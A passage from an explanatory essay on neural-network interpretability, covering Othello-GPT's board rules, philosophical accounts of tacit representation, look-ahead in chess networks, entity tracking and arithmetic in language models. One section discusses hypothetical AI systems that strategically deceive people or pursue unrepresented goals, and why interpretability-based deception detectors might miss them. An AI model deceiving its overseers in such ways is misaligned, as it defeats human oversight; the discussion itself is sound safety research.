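| Fell below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

This is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe. It also suggests that the rules explain only part of the network's computation, because in about 71% of cases across all 60 squares the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Some of the rest may be rules too long for a tree with four questions. But the study also cites 2025 work by Maar that found circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves and don't behave like rules. More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer also had no accurate tree.

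The network doesn't even always compute the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct with the earliest layer at which all the legal moves were. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The same happened when they checked only the squares needed to work out the legal moves. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so cruder rules may be enough to predict them.

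The network still used its internal board in that phase. Edits to the board after move 30 left an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without them. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to reach the same answer, and a researcher who found only one could easily overestimate how much it explains.

### Othello in other networks

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports training seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model made illegal next moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard interpret this as difficulty planning ahead. But a legal first move only leads to another ordinary position, so it isn't clear why the second move should be so much harder.

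To compare the models' internals, they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. When they used no matched examples to find the map, the average similarity between pairs of models after mapping ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. They consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes.

Yuan and Søgaard's comparison is weaker evidence for an internal board. Their models had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so those models can't have had accurate boards and used them well. Two models that only stored the list of moves might also have similar activations, since they read the same games. Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit the activations, so they couldn't tell whether any model used what it shared with the others. Their study does show that many kinds of transformer can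 learn to make legal moves.

The training games seem to matter more than the type of network. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes tests by Vafa and colleagues in which this version accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Expert players reach only a narrow range of positions, so training rarely penalized rules that fail elsewhere.

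Cao and colleagues found that even the better version gave more probability to illegal moves late in the game. The total reached 7.1% by move 58, although the network's top choice was almost always legal. They also fed it games with illegal moves and trained linear probes to detect those moves. The probes could distinguish moves that were illegal because the square was occupied, because the move trapped no opposing discs, or because it was the other player's turn. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

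### A variable without a compact algorithm

A programmer could write the rules of Othello in a few lines. The program would store the board and, after each move, check all eight directions from the new disc and flip the discs it had trapped. The same code would work for every square. Othello-GPT also stores the board but, as far as anyone has found, has no general procedure that works for every square. Its rule for A4, B4 and C4 doesn't apply to the same pattern one column over, which needs a separate rule.

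The network represents the board explicitly as a variable. Showing that it computes this variable with a compact algorithm, meaning a short, general procedure, requires different evidence. Editing D5 in the network's representation tests for the variable, because that single change should make B7 and F3 legal and D6 illegal at once. To test for a compact algorithm, a researcher could damage the part that detects trapped discs on one line and check whether the network also gets worse at predicting moves elsewhere on the board. When Lin and colleagues removed pattern neurons, predictions for the other moves hardly changed, as we would expect if the network used separate rules.

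The edits also don't show that the network has a transition model. They test which moves it predicts are legal on an altered board, but not whether it could work out what that board would look like after the next move. If a general procedure produced the board, we would expect the network to be equally reliable in every position, whereas a large set of partial rules would fail where several of them are wrong together. Lin and colleagues suspect that such failures explain the network's rare illegal moves, but they haven't yet checked.

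## Tacit knowledge and the case of chess programs

The designer of a chess program complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." A player who does this often has to use several moves to rescue the queen, and the remark was a useful prediction because opponents could usually chase the program's queen around the board. Dennett reported that the program explicitly represented many other things, but nothing in it represented the idea that the queen should come out early.

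If Dennett was right, people could reliably describe the program as following a rule even though no tool could find that rule as a separate state inside it.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett distinguished three ways in which a system can represent something, which Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out:

- An explicit representation is physically stored in the system, which can interpret it and use it.
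- An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. A system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.
- A tacit representation is part of how the system works. A pocket calculator's circuits add correctly, but the calculator doesn't store the rules of addition or consult them.

A calculator that looked up its answers in a stored table would represent those sums explicitly. Even the ordinary calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results. Only its knowledge of how to add is tacit. (Psychologists use "explicit" differently. The encyclopedia entry *knowledge, explicit vs implicit* defines explicit knowledge as what a person can bring to mind when asked.)

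Spitzer argues that tacit representations are real representations, because the calculator's circuits carry information about how to add and engineers designed them to do so. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, is stricter, holding that a system knows or believes something only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in the light of evidence. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it doesn't know a rule about stretching. Cummins calls information that doesn't meet this standard "inexplicit information". On both views, an interpretability researcher who looked in the calculator for a state that stands for the rules of addition would not find one.

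### Three ways to bring a queen out early

Cummins asks how Dennett's chess program could contain information about the queen without representing it. He first sets aside an uninteresting case, in which the program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece and builds the goal "bring out the queen" each time it applies the rule. The word "queen" would not appear in the rule, but the goal would be explicit in the program's memory during the game.

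He then describes three kinds of inexplicit information. The first depends on the order in which a system does things. Suppose a program for diagnosing faulty circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Whenever it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if it never recorded this. A chess program might likewise consider its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest and stop at the first acceptable move. If only aggressive moves count as acceptable, and these are rare in the opening, the program will often end up moving its queen too early.

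Information can also depend on the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" lead to Cummins's house, but nobody could tell from them where the house is without following them or using a map. A chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the center of the board. If good opponents respond in ways that leave only its queen able to protect its knights, the program will bring its queen out early in game after game. Cummins remarks that the goal of getting the queen out early then belongs to the opponent. A researcher who studied only the program's internals, however thoroughly, would miss that goal.

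Finally, a program can execute a rule without representing it. Its code might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen". The program explicitly represents the position of the pieces and the stage of the game, because other instructions make it record them. But it carries out the queen instruction without recording it or reasoning about it.

A trained network's parameters are similar to this last case. They determine what the network does, but the network doesn't process them as statements about the world. Its activations can represent a chess position while the preference for some moves over others exists only in how the parameters transform those activations.

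### The regress argument

Dennett also had a general reason to think that some knowledge must be tacit. The argument starts from the opposite assumption and shows that it leads to an infinite regress:

1. Assume that every competence depends on an explicit rule that the system consults.
2. A stored rule does nothing by itself. The system has to select it, interpret it and act on it.
3. Doing this correctly is also a competence.
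4. By the first premise, that competence depends on another explicit rule, which the system also has to apply, and so on without end.
5. A real system stores a finite number of rules and acts after a finite number of steps.

The first premise must therefore be false. A chess program might look up the rule that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side. It still has to apply that rule to the knight on f3, and at some point it must do so without looking anything up. An inner chessboard doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing a move on it is as hard as choosing one on a real board.

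The regress argument is sound, but it shows only that some competence is tacit, without showing which. In an ordinary computer, the regress can stop at the processor's circuits, and all the chess knowledge in the program could still be explicit.

Cummins's distinction between representing a rule and executing it also makes the second premise more precise. A chess program's code may be stored in a file that another program, called an interpreter, reads. The queen instruction is then explicit for the interpreter but not for the chess program. We can't determine from the argument whether a particular goal or reason is explicit in a particular system, so we have to examine the system itself.

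### Reasons spread across a search

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, applied Dennett's distinction to neural networks. He was criticizing the combination of the strong linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction stands for one thing people can understand. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a network, and researchers could check its safety by checking every entry.

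Smith's counterexample was AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how such a search works in Leela Chess Zero, a later engine of the same type. The network's policy output guides which moves the search explores, and its value output predicts who will win from each position the search reaches. The search visits moves with better predictions more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

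Suppose a chess engine's search visits move A 800 times and move B 200 times. Anyone can read these two counts from the engine's memory. A is better because the opponent's best replies to it still lead to good positions, but this emerges from hundreds of separate evaluations. Smith argued that explicit reasons for such a choice may not exist below the level of the entire system.

A system could also pursue a goal without representing it. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, because many separate behaviors add up to that effect, but nothing inside it represents the goal. If an AI system pursued a goal in this way, a catalogue of its features could omit the goal even if every entry were accurate.

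One objection is that the decision is still explicit, since at some point the system must have a state that corresponds to choosing A. Smith accepted this but replied that such a state represents the decision, not the reasons for it. The distinction matters for safety because reading a decision early might allow someone to block a harmful action but would not reveal the action's purpose.

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search, and anyone can save the tree and follow the most visited line to see why A came out ahead. A reason can therefore be tacit and still easy to reconstruct. The search also runs outside the network, so the example doesn't show that a network's own computation works this way. Smith himself said he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's parameters.

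Smith later wrote that he should have called the view wrong, not just possibly wrong. He thought it had probably always failed because of a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for that concept, something must explain how the feature understands it. This is a good objection to treating a catalogue of features as an explanation of understanding, but a defender can reply that features don't need to understand anything, as long as they have the right causes and effects. Whether a catalogue would leave out an important goal is a separate, empirical question.

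### Deception without a deception variable

In 2025 Smith and a co-author extended the argument to one of the main hopes for interpretability, detecting AI systems that deceive people as part of a plan. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* starts from the observation that calling a system strategically deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and aims. To deceive someone strategically, a system needs beliefs about what that person thinks and how they will react. Interpretability instead describes the steps of the network's computation.

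The most convenient possibility is a "simple correspondence", in which one internal variable matches one mental state. Refusal seems to work this way in some language models, where a single direction reliably triggers a refusal to answer. But the essay describes several other possibilities:

- Deception might consist of simpler states, such as a model of the user and a long-term goal, each with its own variable.
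- A network might represent the same thing in several overlapping ways, and use a different one depending on how someone phrases a question.
- Deception might be tacit, a stable pattern in the behavior of the entire system that matches no particular part of it.

The essay illustrates the last possibility with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way they are organized, so the visitor is mistaken to look for it as another building.

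In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that researchers can already sometimes detect when a model believes one thing and says another. The reader suggested that beliefs such as "Paris is the capital of France" probably have simple correspondences inside the model. If so, a detector could flag every statement that contradicts the model's beliefs, including strategic lies. Smith doubted that this would extend to claims such as "this safeguard is adequate". He also pointed out that a model could tell people what they want to hear without keeping track of whether it is true.

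Smith conceded that a probe trained to recognize one particular kind of bad behavior might work without a general theory. This matters because a detector needs only a reliable sign of deception, not a variable that represents it. The essay shows that a search for a deception variable could fail in a deceptive system, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is.

### What a network learns from lists of chess moves

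Chess networks are useful for testing how much of a player's knowledge is explicit, because researchers can calculate the true position and usually the best move. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Like Othello-GPT, they received only the record of moves. The record was text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

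Karvonen trained linear probes to identify which of 13 states each square was in (empty, or occupied by one of six types of piece in either color). The best probe was right 99.6% of the time on new games. The same kind of probe on an untrained network reached 74.7%, probably because at least half the squares are empty at any point in a game.

To test whether the networks used this board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and erased it from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. In 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were then legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5% before the edit. Much of this gain could come from the network no longer moving the missing piece. But only 85.4% of its moves after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone, for example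 because another piece moved to its square. The edits were imperfect and sometimes blurred the network's representation of nearby pieces.

The networks also represented the players' skill. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then added a "high skill" direction to the activations and had the larger network play a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. In normal games, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the direction reduced it to 11.9%.

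These networks therefore represent both the position and the players' skill explicitly. But Cummins's imaginary program also represented the position explicitly, and it had no representation of its rule about the queen. Karvonen's results don't establish whether the networks also represent the reasons for individual moves explicitly.

### Future moves in Leela's network

A good chess player often chooses a move because of what will follow. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, where a black pawn has to capture it, so that a rook can deliver checkmate on h4. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether Leela's network explicitly represents such future moves.

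Jenner and colleagues switched off the tree search and used only the policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. This network receives the current position directly and has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that it solved and a weaker network did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the rook move to h4 in the example is the third move.

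The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. Then they swapped activations from the altered position into the run on the original position, one square at a time. At layer 10, swapping the activations on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

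Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the single weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct first move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of its destination. Interventions of this kind reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

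Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The probe required the first move's destination square as input, but the network's own output supplies that square.

This is strong evidence that Leela's network explicitly represents one kind of reason, although the swaps replaced everything encoded on a square, not just the future move. The result covers difficult puzzles that the network solved, so it may not apply to ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

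In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied this last question using 609 puzzles in which the same network was split roughly evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it compares the two. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although probes decoded the seventh with low accuracy.

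The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. This dependence resembles the specialized rules in Othello-GPT. But the head also seems to respond to the same pattern of captures later in the line, which suggests that the network reuses the mechanism. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network can therefore represent a future move explicitly even if it finds that move using a collection of heuristics.

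### Solutions that the network finds and doesn't play

An explicit reason doesn't always determine what a system does. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move the same network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". In 87.3% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

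The look-ahead still worked in forgotten puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and swaps on that move's square still had unusually large effects. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the positions after each move, its value output also gave the correct move a better chance of winning in 97.0% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They scored the moves favored at each layer with formulas from an older version of Stockfish for qualities such as king safety and threats. Later layers favored safer moves. They then calculated a direction in the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering along this direction recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered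 network solved 519 that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

The steering is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to these mistakes, but it probably does more than stop the network from overriding solutions it had already found. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Most puzzles reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive should help even where it had not found the solution.

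The steering also doesn't show that the network explicitly represents a preference for safety. The researchers derived their direction from how changes in the activations would affect the choice of moves, so the direction reflects a disposition of the network. They acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference. For now, "it prefers to play safe" describes Leela's network much as "it thinks it should get its queen out early" described the program in Dennett's story. The network explicitly represents the sacrifice and the checkmate that justifies it, but the preference that overrides them may be tacit.

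### How much a catalogue of features captures

Researchers have since built catalogues of the kind that Smith criticized. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the attention and MLP layers of a newer Leela network into features, and checks some of the features' labels against rules of chess. The table gives the precision and recall of four labels, defined as for the pattern neurons in Othello-GPT.

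| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A position that the network considers very good | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| A threat of immediate checkmate by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Features match simple facts about the board cleanly but tactical ideas less well. The researchers attribute the low recall to features being narrower than their labels, so that one idea may need many of them.

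They also examined a position in which White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Interventions on the features showed that the network had accounted for the bishop that supports the queen and the rook that defends against it, but had given too much weight to defensive considerations involving White's pawn on g2. These considerations were explicit in the features, but the researchers could discover how strongly they counted only by changing the features and observing the move probabilities.

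Networks that imitate human players have similar features. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that one of them, Maia-3, has features for tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others. These features are most active on the squares involved. But the parts of a network that matter for a tactic can change with the task. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied the player rating given to Maia-3 as an input without changing the network's parameters. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the attention heads that mattered for knight forks were on average 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. A description of what each head does at one rating could therefore be wrong at another.

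A catalogue of features can still reproduce nearly everything a network does. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes one with 16,384 features for an earlier network, Maia-2. When the researchers replaced part of the network's activations with versions rebuilt from these features, its moves and predicted win rates stayed almost the same. If Maia-2 tended to bring its queen out early, the rebuilt version would probably do so too, even if no single feature represented that tendency. A researcher who read only the feature labels could then miss it, and would have to watch the network play some openings to discover it.

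## Language models that succeed by retrieval and partial rules

An Othello transcript doesn't record which discs a move flips, so Othello-GPT has to compute the state of the board. But ordinary text often names every object and place that a later question will be about, so a language model could process the text without keeping any record of the situation, then search it for the answer once the question appears.

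### One puzzle, two methods

Take a puzzle with three boxes. The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and the clock and the jar are in Box 2. Three changes follow, and then the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". One way to complete it is to keep a record of every box and update it after each sentence:

| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | peach | clock, jar |
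| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The last row contains the answer. The other way is to wait until the question names Box 1, then gather every object that a sentence placed there and drop any that a later sentence took out. This gives the peach, the watch and the apple, with none to drop. For Box 2, it would gather the clock and the jar, then drop the jar.

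The two methods give the same answer to every question if a model carries them out correctly, and they differ only internally. A model that kept the full record would already represent the apple's location halfway through the text, before any question made it relevant.

### Probing for a record of every box

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their puzzles had seven boxes and up to 12 changes. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at "the", the last word before the answer, with a separate probe for each of 100 possible objects. The table gives CodeLlama's results for objects that the text mentioned.

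| Probe | What it predicts | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which of the seven boxes the object is in, if any | 0.12 | Below 0.3 |
| Local | Whether the object is in the box the question asks about | 0.5 | Near 0.9 |

The local figure overstates the probes' success because most mentioned objects are in one of the other six boxes, so a probe that always answered "no" would usually be right. By a stricter measure, the local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were really there. At the box number in the question, a couple of words earlier, those figures were only 36% and 9%. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of the box at the very end.

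A third set of probes accurately detected whether the text had mentioned an object at all. So the final activations contain some information about the other boxes' objects, but the probes could not identify which box each object was in.

The models seem to combine all the relevant changes to the queried box in parallel, rather than applying them one at a time from layer to layer. If they applied the changes one at a time, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order in either model, even when they used only puzzles that the model had answered correctly.

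So these models do represent the contents of the box that the question asks about, though imperfectly. The probes didn't find a running record of all the boxes, but one could still exist in a form that linear probes miss. CodeLlama may also lack a record simply because it is poor at these puzzles. With the prompts used for probing, it gave exactly the right contents for at most 28.5% of non-empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B is a better test. After seeing two solved examples, it was right 91.3% of the time when one change affected the box and 57.3% when seven did. The global probes failed on it too, although the researchers trained them on prompts without the solved examples.

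All of this concerns answers a model gives immediately. If a model instead writes out the contents of every box as it goes, it can look them up later in its own text.

### Remembering "the first drink"

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds the right facts on demand in short stories about two characters. In a simplified example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

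According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then takes two steps, which they call lookbacks:

1. At the word "coffee", the model stores the marks "second character" and "second object" next to the mark "second drink". The question about Carla and the cup produces copies of the first two marks at the end of the text. Attention heads match these copies to the stored ones and bring back "second drink".
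2. The model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and copies it into the answer.

The best evidence for this comes from copying activations between two stories. The researchers ran the model on another story, in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, and copied the activations at the last token of that run into the same place in the original run. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original one. We would expect this result if the copied activations meant "the first drink".

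At those middle layers, the model has determined which drink is the answer but has not yet retrieved its name. A researcher who looked there for a representation of coffee could conclude that the model had not yet solved the problem. The experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, none of which involved emptying or refilling a container, so it shows how the model finds a fact but not how it handles a change.

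Tang and colleagues found that adding an object works much the same way. When a sentence puts the watch into Box 1, CodeLlama passes along the watch's position in the text and encodes that position in the same directions it uses for objects that started in a box.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removing an object is harder to implement by lookup, because the text still contains the sentence that placed it in the box. Tang and colleagues compared models' scores for each object with and without a "remove" sentence. In CodeLlama, the sentence raised the scores of most objects but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. The same thing happened to a smaller degree when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

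The researchers suspected that the model attaches a "removed" tag to the object. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect the jar's removal both at the word "jar" and at the box number. When the researchers erased this information only at "jar", the model listed the jar again. Erasing it only at the box number did not change whether the model listed the jar, although the probes had been more accurate there. The tag that the model uses is therefore attached to the object and is not tied to Box 2.

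This shortcut causes no errors in the standard puzzles, because each object exists only once and removing the jar from Box 2 is the same as removing it from the world. The shortcut should fail in puzzles where the two differ, and the researchers wrote three kinds of these, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object. The last two columns show how often erasing the tag at the best layer brought the object back in the failed cases.

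| Puzzle | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

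These failures are strong evidence for the tag, because the researchers predicted them from the model's internals and the standard benchmark had not revealed them. The first puzzle is the least convincing of the three, since a person told to remove a hat from a box that has no hat in it might reasonably assume that the speaker meant the other box. The failure with the two pills can't be explained that way.

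The repair worked less well on the third puzzle, where the model also has to notice that the peach went back in after it came out. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed this puzzle, so it must have some way of taking the order into account. Its 50% repair rate there is based on only a few failures. The larger model also failed much less often on the other two puzzles, and these results don't establish the limits of newer models.

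### Networks trained to follow shuffles

Looking up names isn't enough for some tracking tasks. In a shell game, someone might swap the cups in the first and third positions, then the cups in the second and third. No step names the object under a cup, so the last mention of the object doesn't show where it is now.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models, mostly Pythia-160M, on an abstract version of this game. The models read sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and had to give the arrangement after each shuffle. They learned two methods, neither of which follows the objects one shuffle at a time.

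The first method combines neighboring shuffles. For four shuffles $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, one layer works out the combined effect of $a$ and $b$ and of $c$ and $d$, and the next layer combines the two results:

$$abcd = (ab)(cd)$$

Each layer doubles the length of the stretch of shuffles, so seven layers are enough for $2^7 = 128$ shuffles. For most of the calculation, the activations represent what a series of shuffles would do to any starting arrangement, which is closer to a transition model than to a record of where the objects are.

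The second method uses the fact that every shuffle is equivalent to a series of swaps. The model's early layers compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. The model then finds the correct arrangement among the rest by combining shuffles, as in the first method. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and starting parameters, and sometimes only on the order of the training data.

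Li and colleagues support this with probes and with interventions that restored part of the text's activations at each layer. They add that a model using a given method must show the expected pattern, but that showing the pattern doesn't prove the model uses that method. They also leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language. Tang and colleagues suggest that their models did not because the box puzzles name each object whenever something happens to it. A model can therefore look up the answer and may not need to learn anything more structured.

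### Objects in stories

Language models keep track of things very well in ordinary prose, though this work might lead a reader to expect otherwise. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which a character tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a drawer and a bag. They then asked where one of the objects was.

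Under time pressure, 48 people were right about 75% of the time when they had to type the object's location and 79% when they chose between two options. Their accuracy fell as the stories involved more objects and moves. Language models took an equivalent of the two-option test, which compared the probabilities they gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. Pythia reached human level with 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion, were almost perfect at every level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with made-up words such as "pothlard" changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they were not just guessing based on where familiar objects usually go.

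The study measured only outputs, and Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that it can't identify the method behind them. Its questions also suit retrieval particularly well. In one story, Sophia puts a key into the blue basket and then moves it to the modern box, and the model is asked where the key is. It could answer by taking the key's final location from the last sentence that mentions it. This rule works for every example story in the paper. Asking what a box contains is harder, because the answer may depend on several sentences about different objects. A model could therefore reach near-perfect accuracy on these stories with or without a complete record of the room, or even with no record at all.

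### Neurons for ranges and remainders

Children learn a procedure for addition that works for numbers of any length. A model that adds correctly might have learned such a procedure, memorized the sums, or learned something in between.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies Llama3-8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 300, each of which the model reads as a single token. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From layer 16 onward, the MLP layers compute the answer there, and about 200 neurons in each layer (1.5%) are enough for most of this computation.

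The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. For example, one neuron was strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others responded to a remainder, such as when the first number was even, or to a digit in a particular place. A program that checked for such patterns could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

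The table shows four of the neurons for addition and whether their rules apply to 42 + 212.

| Neuron | Pattern it responds to | Numbers it favors as answers | Applies to 42 + 212? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, number 10226 | A small number, such as a first number up to 50 | No clear pattern | Yes |
| Layer 17, number 1463 | A number that leaves 2 when divided by 5 | Mostly numbers ending in 2 | Yes, for both numbers |
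| Layer 31, number 9208 | A sum between about 240 and 270 | 250 to 259 | Yes |
| Layer 31, number 2919 | A sum with 6 as its tens digit | 63, 163, 164, 363 and similar | No |

The two earlier neurons depend on one number at a time, so they can't identify the sum. They probably supply information to later layers. Neuron 9208 raises the score of the correct answer, 254, but also the scores of its neighbors. If another neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 4, such as 244, 254 and 264, then only 254 is raised by both. Each neuron has a small effect, and the correct answer gets the highest score because more of the rules raise it.

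Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It resembles Othello-GPT, whose pattern neurons each handle a few lines on the board. To test it, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and fell less on other sums. They also tested individual sums, and found that switching off neurons from the rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't.

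This is good evidence that the neurons do what their labels suggest. It is weaker evidence that the model has no general method, because the researchers chose the types of pattern by looking at the plots. A neuron that is part of a more unified calculation could also look like a detector for a range or a remainder.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe what such a unified calculation might be. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and started with how the models encode a single number $a$. The activations roughly follow a straight line, along which numbers are ordered by size, combined with four circles:

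$$h_a \approx C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here $C$ is a matrix of fitted weights, and the cosine and sine appear once for each $T$. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Each circle returns to its starting point after $T$ steps, so the circle with $T = 10$ gives a number's last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ shows whether the number is odd or even.

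On a dial, adding numbers means adding turns. For 36 + 59:

| Steps on the dial | 36 points to | 59 points to | The sum points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last dial seems to make the others unnecessary, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would change the answer. On the dial with 10 steps they are 36 degrees apart. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195. A network can add the turns using the standard formula

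$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

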